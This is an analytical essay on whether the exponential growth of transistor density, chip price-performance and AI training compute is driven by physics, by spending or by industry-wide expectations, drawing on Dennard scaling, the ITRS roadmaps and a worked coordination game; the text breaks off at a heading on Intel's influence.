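# Do exponential hardware trends reflect technology or shared expectations? Moore's law and the forecasting of compute growth

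## What the hardware trends measure and what is in dispute

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny electrical switches, on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described the pattern in 1965, when the interval was about a year. Intel's *Press Kit* now gives it as two years. Other measures of computing have also grown by a roughly constant factor each year. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence rely on two of them, the computing speed a dollar buys and the computation used to train one AI model.

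Few people dispute that these quantities have grown enormously. The dispute is over why the growth has been so regular when the hardware arrives in separate steps, such as a new manufacturing process, chip model or data centre. The regularity might come from the technology, from money and accumulated experience, or from firms' shared expectations about when the next step is due.

### Three quantities

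Moore's original claim was narrower than the law that now bears his name. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) counted components (resistors and diodes as well as transistors) on whichever circuit had the lowest cost per component. That circuit then had about 50 components, and the number had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components by 1975 (ten doublings from about 64). He had thin evidence for this trend, since he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

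A decade later the doubling had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth into three sources. Since 1959 the component count had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and designs that wasted less of the chip's surface for the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought that designers had nearly exhausted this third source, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years "by the end of the decade". In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) wrote that growth had slowed to the rate he predicted, but conceded that it had done so immediately. Other people later used his name for trends in other quantities and with other doubling times.

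Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point that a chip does per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the peak FLOP/s of a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once, by its inflation-adjusted purchase price. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the price-performance of recent AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

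The measures differ, though. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's score. It then averages over the chips customers bought in a quarter, weighted by spending. On this measure, price-performance can rise when buyers switch to a better chip that was already on sale. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend is 36% to 66% a year. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real workloads may run well below them.

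Training compute, the total number of operations used to train one AI model, has grown much faster than the other two. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, and lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Better chips explain only part of this growth, because developers also use more chips at once and run them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4x a year.

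Growth in training compute can be roughly divided between spending and hardware. Training costs rise about 3.5x a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, and price-performance improves 1.49x a year. Multiplying the two gives about 5.2x, close to the observed 5x, though the periods do not match exactly, so the agreement may be partly luck. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of that growth comes from spending. This fits Epoch AI's longer series, which shows 4.4x growth a year since 2010 and attributes most of it to increased spending. Charts of training compute therefore mostly reflect growing budgets, although they often appear beside Moore's law as if the two trends had the same source.

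### What a process generation is

Chip makers increase density by moving from one version of the manufacturing technology, called a process generation or node, to the next. For years the industry set out the coming generations in a shared timetable, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) defined a node as a shrink to about 0.7 of the previous linear size. The size used was the half-pitch of a memory chip, roughly half the distance from one wire to the next in its densest pattern. The sequence in nanometres (billionths of a metre) was 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45.

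Shrinking a transistor's width and length to 0.7 of their former size cuts its area to about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many transistors fit on the same piece of silicon. Two generations of this halve the lengths and quadruple the density, to a close approximation. The count per chip can grow faster than shrinking alone allows if the maker also enlarges the chip or wastes less space on it, as Moore's factors for the years before 1975 show.

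The ratio between the names of two recent chip generations does not give the gain in density between them. According to the successor to the ITRS, quoted in EDACafe (2020), chips then sold as "5 nanometre" had metal wires that repeated every 36 nanometres at their closest, which made them 18-nanometre chips under the old definition.

### From steps to yearly growth

A step has a size, S, which is the factor gained, and a wait, W, which is the number of years since the previous upgrade. If g is the equivalent yearly growth factor, then g multiplied by itself W times must equal S, so

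g = S^(1/W).

An upgrade of 2.5x every two years is equivalent to growth of about 58% a year, because the square root of 2.5 is about 1.58. Dividing the 150% gain evenly into 75% a year would overstate the growth, because 1.75 × 1.75 is about 3.1. For an upgrade of S times every W years, the doubling time is W × ln 2 / ln S, which is about a year and a half in this example.

These numbers are realistic. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the future of AI scaling, puts the chips in the largest training systems of 2024 at 1×10^15 FLOP/s each and those planned for 2026 at 2.5×10^15. The newer chips also cost more, about $55,000 each against $45,000, including servers, networking and buildings. Speed per chip therefore rises 2.5x over the two years, but speed per dollar rises only about 2.05x, or 1.43x a year.

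Each process generation raises transistor density by a factor that is nearly fixed by definition, so the annual growth rate depends mainly on the time between generations. Density grows 26% a year if it doubles every three years and 41% a year if it doubles every two. The ITRS printed smaller figures, 10.9% and 15.9%, because it applied the formula to lengths, so reading them as growth in transistors would greatly understate that growth.

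The time between generations depends on when a generation counts as having arrived. The ITRS generally required a factory to ship more than 10,000 units a month and a second company to start production within three months. Its earlier chronology dated the 250 nm generation to 1997, two years after the 350 nm generation. The date moved to 1998 after memory makers supplied data under a stricter test, which required customers to have qualified the product. The new date alone lowered the implied growth in density over that step from 41% to 26% a year.

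Average growth rates also hide the steps in which hardware improves. A doubling every two years and a quadrupling every four both average 1.41x a year, but three years after an upgrade, the first has produced a 2x gain and the second none. The problem is worse over short periods, because the result depends heavily on the start and end dates. If upgrades of 2.5x arrive every two years, measuring from the day before one upgrade to the day after the next captures two upgrades in about two years and gives a rate of 2.5x a year, while measuring from the day after the first to the day before the second shows no growth.

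### Shape and cause

The shape of hardware progress, whether a smooth curve or a staircase, does not establish the cause of its average slope. Writers often confuse the two, usually by arguing that because hardware improves in steps and the steps come on schedule, the schedule must be producing the progress. The table shows why this does not follow, with each cell describing a mechanism by which the cause at the top could produce the shape at the left.

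| | Technology | Spending and experience | Shared expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smooth curve** | Engineers remove defects and refine designs a little at a time | Costs fall slightly with each additional unit that factories make | Many firms aim at the same published line and reach it on different dates |
| **Steps** | A shrink has to wait for a new tool or material, and then comes all at once | Factories and data centres come in large units, so firms save up for each one | Firms launch each generation when customers and rivals expect it |

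All six cells are plausible, so finding steps in the data, even regularly spaced ones, does not rule out any column. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A company that started each new data centre when it finished the last would produce evenly spaced steps without a roadmap or any beliefs about what its rivals were doing.

The shape of a trend also depends on how much the data are aggregated. Moore noted in 2006 that a plot of all the transistors the industry shipped each year had no bumps, although new process generations had arrived every two or three years. Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth for AI chips averages over growth of 6% a year up to mid-2024 and roughly a doubling each year after that, once spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Separating the three suspected causes takes other evidence, ideally a case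 in which one changed and the other two did not. Such cases are rare because roadmaps influence budgets and budgets pay for the tools.

The technology view is that the pace follows from the materials and from the order in which engineers can solve problems, and that people can do little to change it. The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, attributes a position of this kind to Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*. The spending-and-experience view is that computing gets cheaper because firms invest more and make more of it; Moore himself wrote in 2006 that his law "is really about economics". The expectations view is that firms keep to a timetable because each believes that its suppliers and competitors will, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. Mody reports that another historian, David Brock, likens the law to an act of legislation by the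 industry's leading institutions, and *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces how a forecast that Moore kept revising came to have that force. Mollick also quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that scholars had studied the effects of the pattern but hardly ever its causes.

As long as the inputs keep growing as they have, all three views support extending the trend line in compute forecasts. Their forecasts differ when one of the inputs changes, and some changes are already foreseeable. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop lengthening at about nine months, a limit that the trend reaches around 2027. Epoch AI also points out that the leading AI companies have been expanding their computing power faster than the world as a whole. That can last only until they hold most of the supply, after which their growth depends on total chip production.

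Money is the largest of these inputs. Nesov calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows about 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026, mainly because their owners spend more on each one. If spending levelled off, growth would fall to the rate at which price-performance improves, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years. He does not particularly expect spending to level off. In the discussion under the essay, he accepted about 1.55x a year as a plausible average for 2028 to 2045, with spending growing about 1.1x a year over the whole period. He expected a painful slump in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base, rather than a gradual rise.

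One commenter there asked why the 1.4x figure should hold at all. Chip designers pay for research out of sales, so if sales stop growing, research will too, and efficiency gains might shrink to almost nothing. Nesov replied that he was using the figure as an anchor and was not sure of it, and that the slowdown would be worse if it failed to hold. 1.4x is a fairly safe minimum if technology drives the gains, but a product of the boom if spending does. Epoch AI's price data for AI chips since 2023 cannot show which view is right, because spending on those chips rose steeply throughout.

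## The view that the technology itself sets the pace

The main reason to expect hardware to keep improving even without a spending boom is that smaller transistors are better in almost every respect. They switch faster and use less power, and more of them fit on a chip. On the technology view, engineers were bound to discover and exploit this, so the exponential trend would have appeared regardless of what anyone expected.

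### Dennard scaling

In 1974, a team at IBM led by Robert Dennard published rules for shrinking the MOSFET, the kind of transistor inside microprocessors. A MOSFET has an electrode, the gate, on a thin layer of insulation above the silicon. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field, which lets current flow through the silicon underneath. If the transistor shrinks but the voltage stays the same, the field gets stronger, because the same voltage acts across a shorter distance. Dennard's team kept the field constant by lowering the voltage in proportion to the dimensions.

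Suppose that every dimension and the voltage fall to 1/k of their old values, where k is about 1.4 for one process generation. Then:

- Area falls to 1/k², the halving that comes with each process generation.
- The gate's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it falls to 1/k.
- Thinner insulation raises the current by a factor of k, but the current also depends on the square of the voltage, which cuts it by k². Overall it falls to 1/k.
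- Delay is the time the current takes to charge the gate, or capacitance times voltage divided by current. It falls to 1/k, so the transistor switches about 1.4x as fast.
- Power is voltage times current, so it falls to 1/k², or about half.

Power and area both halve, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. A chip of the old size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, run each of them 1.4x as fast and get no hotter. That is nearly three times as much switching for the same power (k³, with k = 1/0.7).

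All of this depends on lowering the voltage, as a comparison for a shrink to 0.7 of the old dimensions shows.

| | Voltage lowered to 0.7 | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Area per transistor** | 0.49x | 0.49x |
| **Delay** | 0.7x | 0.49x |
| **Power per transistor** | 0.49x | 1.43x |
| **Power per unit area** | 1x | 2.9x |

Shrinking a transistor without lowering its voltage makes it faster, but two such generations running at full speed would multiply the heat per unit area by about 8.5. Lowering the voltage keeps the electric field and heat density the same, so the designer can apply the same rules again and get the same gains, which is why each shrink made the next one worth having. Moore said of chips that "by making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously", whereas in most engineering a gain in speed requires more power or a higher price.

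In *MOSFET Scaling*, Critchlow calls scaling "the driver" of large-scale chip technology. His history of 1970 to 1998 focuses on power multiplied by delay, which is the energy a transistor needs to switch once. Under Dennard's rules, this energy falls with each generation to 1/k³ of its previous value, or about a third.

Several people found the principle independently, as one would expect if it follows from the physics. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 technical report on scaling by Thomas Stanley and a 1972 paper by Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead. Douglas Engelbart made a looser version of the argument at a conference in 1960, starting from his work on model aircraft in wind tunnels.

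Dennard's rules give the size of a step and explain why a firm would want to take it, but none of them specifies how long the step takes. To derive a pace from the physics, one also has to assume that the engineering problems of each generation take about as long to solve as those of the last, and Dennard scaling gives no reason to assume this.

It is also unclear how much of Moore's law needs Dennard scaling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) claims in its title that Moore's law depends on it. This seems right for the old combination of more transistors, higher speed and constant heat. It seems too strong for the transistor count alone, since chipmakers kept adding transistors, as extra processor cores, after heat stopped clock speeds from rising.

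### Kelly's argument from the materials

Kevin Kelly made a broader case in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published in The Technium in 2009. He accepted that firms use the curve to set their targets, but argued that the curve "originates within the technology", because exponential improvement often starts before anyone has noticed it, when expectations could hardly be driving it. The density of magnetic disks had been growing exponentially since 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article and about 50 years before anyone named the pattern. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves of falling DNA sequencing costs, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall.

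This is a good argument against the idea that a famous public forecast caused the growth. It is weaker against the idea that expectations caused it, because a firm can follow a private schedule. In Kelly's own account of the disk industry, IBM did this from 1956 to 1991, setting the pace at about 25% a year. Its patents let it set that pace and still make a comfortable profit. So for most of the time before the disk trend had a name, one company was choosing its rate.

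Kelly's second argument is that belief alone cannot produce exponential improvement. Investors would have welcomed solar panels and batteries that doubled in performance every two years, but neither did, even though solar cells, like computer chips, are made of silicon. The solar example is weaker now because panel prices fell steeply in the years after he wrote. Even if they had not, the example would show only that belief does not produce an exponential without suitable technology. Belief might still be necessary where the technology is suitable, or might determine how fast it improves.

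Kelly thinks a technology is suited to sustained exponential improvement if it works better when it is smaller. His examples all involve miniaturisation, whereas aircraft and car engines have to move large masses and are limited by the energy this requires. He adds that technologies in the same economy improve at different rates. In his data, processor power doubled every 21 months and memory density every 16, and he attributes the difference to something intrinsic to each technology.

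Mark Kryder, then the chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, gave Kelly a more mundane explanation for why so many of these technologies double every year or two. A company takes one or two years to design, test and manufacture an improvement, and almost any engineer can manage a factor of two in that time, while a factor of five or ten is very hard. On this account, the doubling time comes from how firms organise development. Kelly replied that engineers work to similar cycles on steel and electric motors without getting exponential improvement. That is fair, but it again concerns which technologies can improve exponentially and does not explain their rate.

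The Technium concludes that the progression is inevitable but "its slope is not". In 1990 IBM responded to faster-moving competitors by ordering its engineers to improve disk density by 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100%. Over that period the doubling time fell from about three years to less than one. The cost of long-distance communication halved every 79 months until American deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards. For a forecaster, conceding that the slope is not inevitable abandons most of the claim that technology sets the pace, because a forecast of compute depends on the slope.

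### A century of computing machines

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, offers evidence that predates the chip. He estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, starting with the calculating machines of about 1900. His plot covers electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn a similar curve in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

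Proponents of this view argue from these plots that no roadmap could have coordinated the makers of mechanical calculators with the makers of chips. Each technology follows an S-curve, with slow early progress, a rapid middle and then a plateau as it approaches its limits. When one technology levels off, another takes over, and the successive curves add up to a long exponential. If the growth continues even when every part of the machine has been replaced, it seems to belong to computation in general.

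Kurzweil's plot rises by about 14 powers of ten between 1900 and 2000, equivalent to one doubling every 2.15 years. Kelly describes the plot as evidence of an "unobserved constant", but the points bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, where a constant growth rate would give a straight line. The essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends the plot to 2023 and fits a curve by eye whose doubling time keeps shrinking, reaching 0.93 years in 2023. Because the same points can support either a steady pace or an accelerating one, it is hard to infer a natural rate from them.

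The choice of machines also matters a great deal. The essay adds a single chip, a $270 AMD graphics card, and its author remarks that good but not outstanding hardware usually has the best price-performance. A plot of the cheapest computation available each year therefore measures something different from a plot of the most famous machines. The definition of a calculation can matter just as much. The author credits Nvidia's RTX 4090 with about 83 trillion operations a second, but a commenter points out that its specialised circuits can do about 660 trillion on 8-bit numbers, an eightfold difference, or three doublings, for the same chip at the same price.

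The choice of starting date causes similar trouble. Another commenter, a former chip designer, looked at how long the best price-performance took to improve 100-fold. It took six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven to 2023. The doubling time therefore rose from about 0.9 years to 1.7, over a period when the century-long fit shows progress speeding up. The author would reply that a short window captures only one technology as its improvement slows. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any slowdown can count as the end of an S-curve whose successor has yet to arrive.

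These plots also have a subtler selection bias, because people draw them after the newer technologies have succeeded. Relays and vacuum tubes appear on the line because they led to something better. Estimating how reliably a new technology arrives in time would also require counting technologies that reached a plateau and had no successor, which a plot of computing machines necessarily leaves out.

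### Growth at three levels

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis start from the same puzzle about jumps between technologies. They call the self-fulfilling explanation of Moore's law "too weak", because consensus alone does not produce such gains in other industries. It could not, for example, produce a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol. They argue instead that exponential growth in computing needs the chips, the complete systems and the community of users to grow together.

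At the chip level, supporters of this view cite Dennard scaling and the regularity of chips. A chip is one of the few machines made of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, in which twice as many parts can do twice as much calculation.

A complete computer also needs memory, cooling, connections between chips and work that it can divide up. Suppose a program takes time a for steps that must happen in order and time b for steps that can run in parallel. On n processors it takes a + b/n. If a is a tenth of the total, adding processors can never make the program more than ten times as fast. But if users have enough data to give every processor its own share, the work done in the same time is a + bn, which grows with n. Denning and Lewis think this explains how systems kept improving after single processors stopped getting much faster. The fastest computers gained about twelve powers of ten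 between 1965 and 2015, a doubling every 1.25 years.

If each user persuades others to adopt a technology at a constant rate, a, the number of users grows as e^(at) until few people remain to persuade, and then growth flattens. Manufacturers need this growth because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so they have to sell each generation of chips to a larger market. When growth in one technology or market flattens, firms move to another.

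Denning and Lewis are persuasive that a shared forecast could not have produced all this alone, because growth also required overcoming every bottleneck in the system and finding customers. But the conditions they describe for exponential growth to continue don't determine its rate. In the model of adoption, for instance, the parameter *a* could take almost any value. The speed of the fastest computer is also poor evidence that technology sets the pace, since a government can buy a faster machine by paying for more processors. Denning and Lewis themselves note that this growth may be slowing because the supercomputer market is slowing.

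Their third level belongs to the spending view, because if the next generation of chips depends on a larger market for the current one, the technology can't be setting the pace by itself.

### Tuomi's criticism

The Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi rejected this view in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), arguing that there was no regular exponential for technology to explain. He fitted trends to Intel's processors and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months within the Pentium families of the 1990s.

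He also showed how much freedom people have when they draw such charts. A memory chip that stored 16 kilobits was available in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983, and a chart could use either date. Choosing between dates in this way makes it easy to produce a straight line. A higher transistor count also doesn't always reflect better manufacturing. In 1998, the count for Intel's Celeron processor rose from 7.5 million to 19 million within months because Intel moved memory onto the chip.

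Tuomi's data fit Moore's prediction better than Tuomi acknowledges. He counted every processor Intel released, including later variants of existing designs, and repeated releases with the same number of transistors flatten a fitted line. His endpoints alone, 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, give a doubling time of just over two years, close to the rate Moore predicted in 1975. Tuomi is right that the popular figure of 18 months is far off, since at that rate the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than it did. The long-run average therefore stayed close to Moore's prediction while the rate varied over shorter periods, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a fixed physical process produced the growth year by year.

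He made a mistake in calculating how fast prices fell. He converted a fall of 30% a year into a halving time of 32 months, which is how long a price rising 30% a year takes to double. The correct figure is 23 months. One set of estimates he cites shows desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, falling 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. He gives this as a halving every 24 months and concludes that prices never fell as fast as the popular version of the law requires. They actually halved about every 16 months on those estimates, slightly faster than the law requires. Another study he cites found a fall of only 17% a year for nearly the same period, or a halving in about 45 months. Because the estimates differ so much, I think the conclusion to keep is his more modest one, that nobody knew how to measure the quality-adjusted price of computing.

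Kurzweil published a response, and Tuomi a rejoinder, but they were partly defending claims about different quantities. Irregular transistor counts at Intel barely weaken Kurzweil's century-long curve of calculations per dollar, because he expects progress in individual technologies to speed up and slow down. The criticism of how people date machines and adjust for quality does apply to his curve. It is more serious there than for Intel's chips, because a mechanical calculator and a microprocessor have so little in common that their quality is hard to compare.

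Tuomi's objection to technological determinism would hold even if the charts were perfect. When a quantity grows exponentially at a fixed rate, its growth depends only on its current size, so explaining chips this way implies that nothing outside the industry matters. He thought history contradicted this. The speed ratings of Intel's processors stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982, and the industry went through a severe slump in the middle of the decade. New uses, first the personal computer and later the internet, repeatedly revived the industry. He attributed its progress to the unusual economic conditions under which it had grown, and also rejected the explanation that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

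### What the view predicts

If the technology sets the pace, announcements should make little difference. A more ambitious roadmap would not speed up progress, and a consensus that Moore's law was over would not stop it. Kelly argues that even if every other firm stopped, a single maverick could still profit by shrinking transistors further, and its rivals would have to follow. In the disk industry, however, progress did speed up after IBM raised its target, although IBM also raised its research budget, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

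If technology sets the pace, the pace should change when engineers reach a physical limit. The change should appear in the quantity that the limit affects, and at about the same time for all manufacturers, because they work with the same materials. It is hard to know in advance which obstacles are limits. IBM scientists predicted in 1978, and again in 1988, that Moore's law had ten years left, and Moore expected it to stop at 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997. The date of reaching a real limit can still be predicted fairly well, because if density doubles every two years, a tenfold error in estimating the limit moves the date by less than seven years.

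In Kurzweil's version of the view, price-performance will instead keep improving past the limit because another technology will take over. The 2023 essay estimates that ordinary exponential growth would make computation about 10x cheaper by 2030, while the accelerating curve would make it about 1000x cheaper. The second figure looks too high even under the essay's own assumptions, since doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives less than 200x, and the doubling time would have to shrink very quickly to reach 1000x.

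Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips since 2023 would give growth of about 16x over seven years, or about 35x at the top of its range. The comparison is rough because that rate averages many purchases, while the long-run plots use individual machines. Even so, the accelerating curve would need a large jump before 2030, and Kurzweil's plot doesn't indicate which technology would produce it.

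## The view that shared expectations set the schedule

Dennard scaling gives firms a reason to take each step in shrinking transistors, but it doesn't determine when they take it. On the expectations view, firms time each step according to what they believe about one another.

### Belief as a cause

Carver Mead, the Caltech computer scientist who co-wrote the 1972 paper on scaling, said of Moore's law in a 1992 video that "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief" (quoted in Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*). Mead said that Moore's observation "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". Some researchers then did calculations and found that it could, which gave other people permission to believe it too. After two or three generations, engineers were willing to believe in a couple more without knowing how they would build them.

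Mead's account depends on physics as well as belief. If the physical calculations had shown that smaller transistors would fail, Moore's observation would not have encouraged anyone for long. Mead's claim departs from the technology view only in its last step, when engineers committed themselves to generations that nobody yet knew how to make.

Similarly, Moore told an interviewer in 1996 that once a pattern like this is established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The American trade association published a roadmap with a new generation every three years, and everyone in the industry knew that a firm would fall behind if it did not keep to that schedule.

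The fear of falling behind explains why no firm wants to go slower than the curve, but not why none goes faster. A firm that fears its rivals would be glad to beat them, as chipmakers tried to do in the race to sell 64-kilobit memory chips. Rivalry alone should push the industry to the fastest pace that technology and money allow, regardless of the published curve. The schedule can matter only if being early also puts a firm at a disadvantage.

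Some of the history that Schaller collects is hard to reconcile with Mead's view. In 1982 the historians Braun and Macdonald wrote that "no-one expects Moore's Law to hold for very much longer", and they wondered whether the 256-kilobit memory chip would be the last of its line. By 1996 the leading memory chips held 64 times as much. When a journalist asked experts that year how much longer the law would hold, some said three to five years at most and others said at least 20. If progress depended on faith in the long-run trend, this much doubt should have slowed it.

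Mead's remark about believing in "a couple more" generations suggests how firms can agree on a schedule while doubting that the law will last another decade. They have to order equipment for the next generation or two, so they need to agree only on those dates.

### Trajectories and legislation

In a related argument about technical change in general, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared a technology's path of development to an institution. The path persists partly because engineers and managers expect it to, and so put their effort into it and neglect the alternatives. If they stopped expecting it to continue, they would move their effort elsewhere and the path would end, even if nothing physical had changed. Economists, by contrast, often wrote of a "natural trajectory" that a technology would follow by its own momentum. Giovanni Dosi, for example, wrote in 1984 that the doubling of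 components was "almost a 'natural law' of the industry".

The expectation that transistors will keep shrinking gives a firm a reason to work on shrinking them, but not a reason to choose a two-year schedule over a three-year one. David Brock's comparison of Moore's law to legislation comes closer to explaining the rate, because a statute can contain a number. Brock wrote that the law "has not and will not happen of its own accord", and that the industry's leading institutions keep it in force because it helps them coordinate.

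Cyrus Mody's essay in IEEE Spectrum explains why the chip industry needed a common target. Fairchild, where Moore worked before Intel, and then Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and turned results into products within months. Intel left long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. As other chipmakers copied this model, the long-range work moved to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments. These organisations depended on one another but could not see everything the others were doing.

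The comparison with legislation is weakest on enforcement, because no court punishes a firm that misses the date. According to Mody, firms comply because they believe their collaborators and competitors are locked in, and even chief executives feel they have little choice. Moore's law is therefore more like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Each driver has a strong reason to follow it as long as the others do, although the opposite rule would work just as well.

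Mody's account also implies that expectations should have mattered more as the industry divided up its research. Component counts roughly doubled every year between 1959 and 1975, before most of that division and long before chipmakers had a common roadmap. Coordination between separate organisations therefore cannot be the main explanation for the early exponential growth. It is a more plausible explanation for the schedule from the 1980s onwards.

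### Why suppliers need a date

A chipmaker needs several new things at once to make a new generation of chips. It needs a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon with light, and a light-sensitive coating that can hold the finer pattern. It also needs tools to etch the pattern and deposit metal in it, design software that contains the rules for the new transistors, and a factory in which all of these work together. Different companies supply most of them, and a machine that prints finer lines earns nothing if no coating can hold those lines.

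A supplier that finishes early has spent its money before anyone can use the product. Its engineers and equipment sit idle, and its customers may change their requirements in the meantime. If it finishes late, its customers may have bought from a rival or found a way to keep using the old tool, and it then has to wait for the next technology generation to try again. So each supplier does best if it is ready when the others are, and it needs to know that date years in advance.

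Software developers had a similar problem, which Schaller describes as a feedback loop of expectations. They write for the computers customers will own when the program comes out, so they assume faster processors and more memory than customers have today. The finished program runs slowly on old machines, which gives customers a reason to buy new ones, and those purchases reward chipmakers for keeping to the trend.

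Schaller supports this with counts of program length by Nathan Myhrvold, a research director at Microsoft, who claimed that software had grown "even faster than Moore's Law". But Myhrvold's figures show software growing at about the same pace as the chips or more slowly. The Basic programming language grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million 20 years later, doubling every 2.9 years. Microsoft Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about two million by the mid-1990s, doubling roughly every two years. Lines of code are only a crude guide to how much hardware a program needs, however. The loop may still have existed, since a faster processor is worth more to someone whose programs need it.

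### How the roadmaps worked

In late 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, published the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a consensus forecast through 2010. Its central assumption, stated in its second paragraph, was "an extension of industry history according to Moore's law". So the planners started with the density that the trend implied for each year and worked out what every tool and material would have to do by then, rather than adding up what each supplier thought it could deliver.

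In 1998 the American association joined with its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to produce the international version, the ITRS. Working groups, eventually 17 of them, each took one area, such as lithography, wiring or testing. They published tables covering about the next 15 years, with a column for each year and a row for each requirement. One row might give the width of the finest lines, and another how accurately a machine had to align one layer of the pattern with another.

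The groups also coloured the cells white if manufacturers already had a solution, yellow if they knew of one but had not yet brought it into production, and red if nobody knew of one that would work in a factory. Engineers called the part of the table filled with red cells the "red brick wall".

A university or an equipment maker could see from a red cell which problem would hold everyone up, and by what year someone had to solve it. This might explain how an industry could keep regular dates when its problems varied so much in difficulty. Hutcheson and Hutcheson, whom Schaller quotes, compared the route to a "harrowing obstacle course". If every generation had received the same effort, the hard ones should have taken longer than the easy ones. With a published date, firms can instead put more money and people into whatever threatens it.

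The roadmap's published tables did not bind any company. Each edition carried a disclaimer that it was for technology assessment only and took no account of commercial considerations for individual products. The working groups updated the tables every year and rewrote them fully every second year, so they could quietly change a date that the industry was going to miss. The final edition covering a given year is therefore poor evidence that firms followed the roadmap. A fair test has to use the dates that the groups published several years earlier.

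### A coordination game

A small game with invented numbers shows how firms can keep to a date simply because everyone expects it. Four firms separately make a lithography machine, a coating, design software and the chip itself. None can finish sooner than 18 months after the launch of the previous generation, and the new generation launches when the slowest firm is ready.

Each firm spends $240 million on its part. From the launch until month 60, when demand for the generation ends, each earns $10 million a month. A firm that is ready before the launch also pays $5 million a month for idle staff and equipment. If the launch comes in month T and a firm was ready in month t, its profit in millions of dollars is

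10 × (60 − T) − 240 − 5 × (T − t).

With no idle time, each firm makes $180 million from a launch in month 18 and breaks even on a launch in month 36. The table gives one firm's profit when the other three are all ready in the same month.

| | This firm ready in month 18 | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Others ready in month 18** | **180** | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| **Others ready in month 24** | 90 | **120** | 60 | 0 |
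| **Others ready in month 30** | 0 | 30 | **60** | 0 |
| **Others ready in month 36** | −90 | −60 | −30 | **0** |

In every row, the firm does best by matching the others. A firm that is early pays for idle equipment without bringing the launch forward, and one that is late delays the launch and loses sales. Any month from 18 to 36 can therefore be an equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its date alone. Costs and physics set the range, and the date within it depends on expectations.

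The choice of launch date greatly affects growth. Suppose that each generation doubles density and that the same range of launch dates is possible after every launch. Density grows 59% a year if launches come every 18 months and 26% a year if they come every 36 months. After ten years it has risen about 100-fold on the first schedule and about tenfold on the second, although the technology and customers are the same in both cases.

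One objection is that all four firms make more money from an earlier launch, so if they can talk to one another, they should agree on month 18. The technology would then set the pace, and the roadmap would only help the industry reach it.

One answer is that month 18 is risky. If each of the four firms has a 90% chance of being ready by then, all four will be ready only 66% of the time. With 20 firms, the figure is 12%. A firm that doubts the others will avoid preparing for the earliest date, which gives the others a reason to be cautious too, so a committee that wants people to trust its dates will choose later ones.

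Firms may also disagree about when the next generation should begin. A toolmaker may want an early date because it sells nothing new until then. A chipmaker that is still earning well from factories it has already paid for may prefer to wait, because it loses some of that income when the new generation arrives.

Competition limits how long the industry can wait. If a second group of firms could launch in month 24, customers would leave a group that planned to launch in month 30. But the second group would need its own toolmakers, or would have to persuade the shared ones to move early. In this game, Kevin Kelly's maverick, who keeps shrinking transistors after everyone else has stopped, couldn't manufacture a finished design because no one would have built the machines for it.

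### Intel's influence on the date

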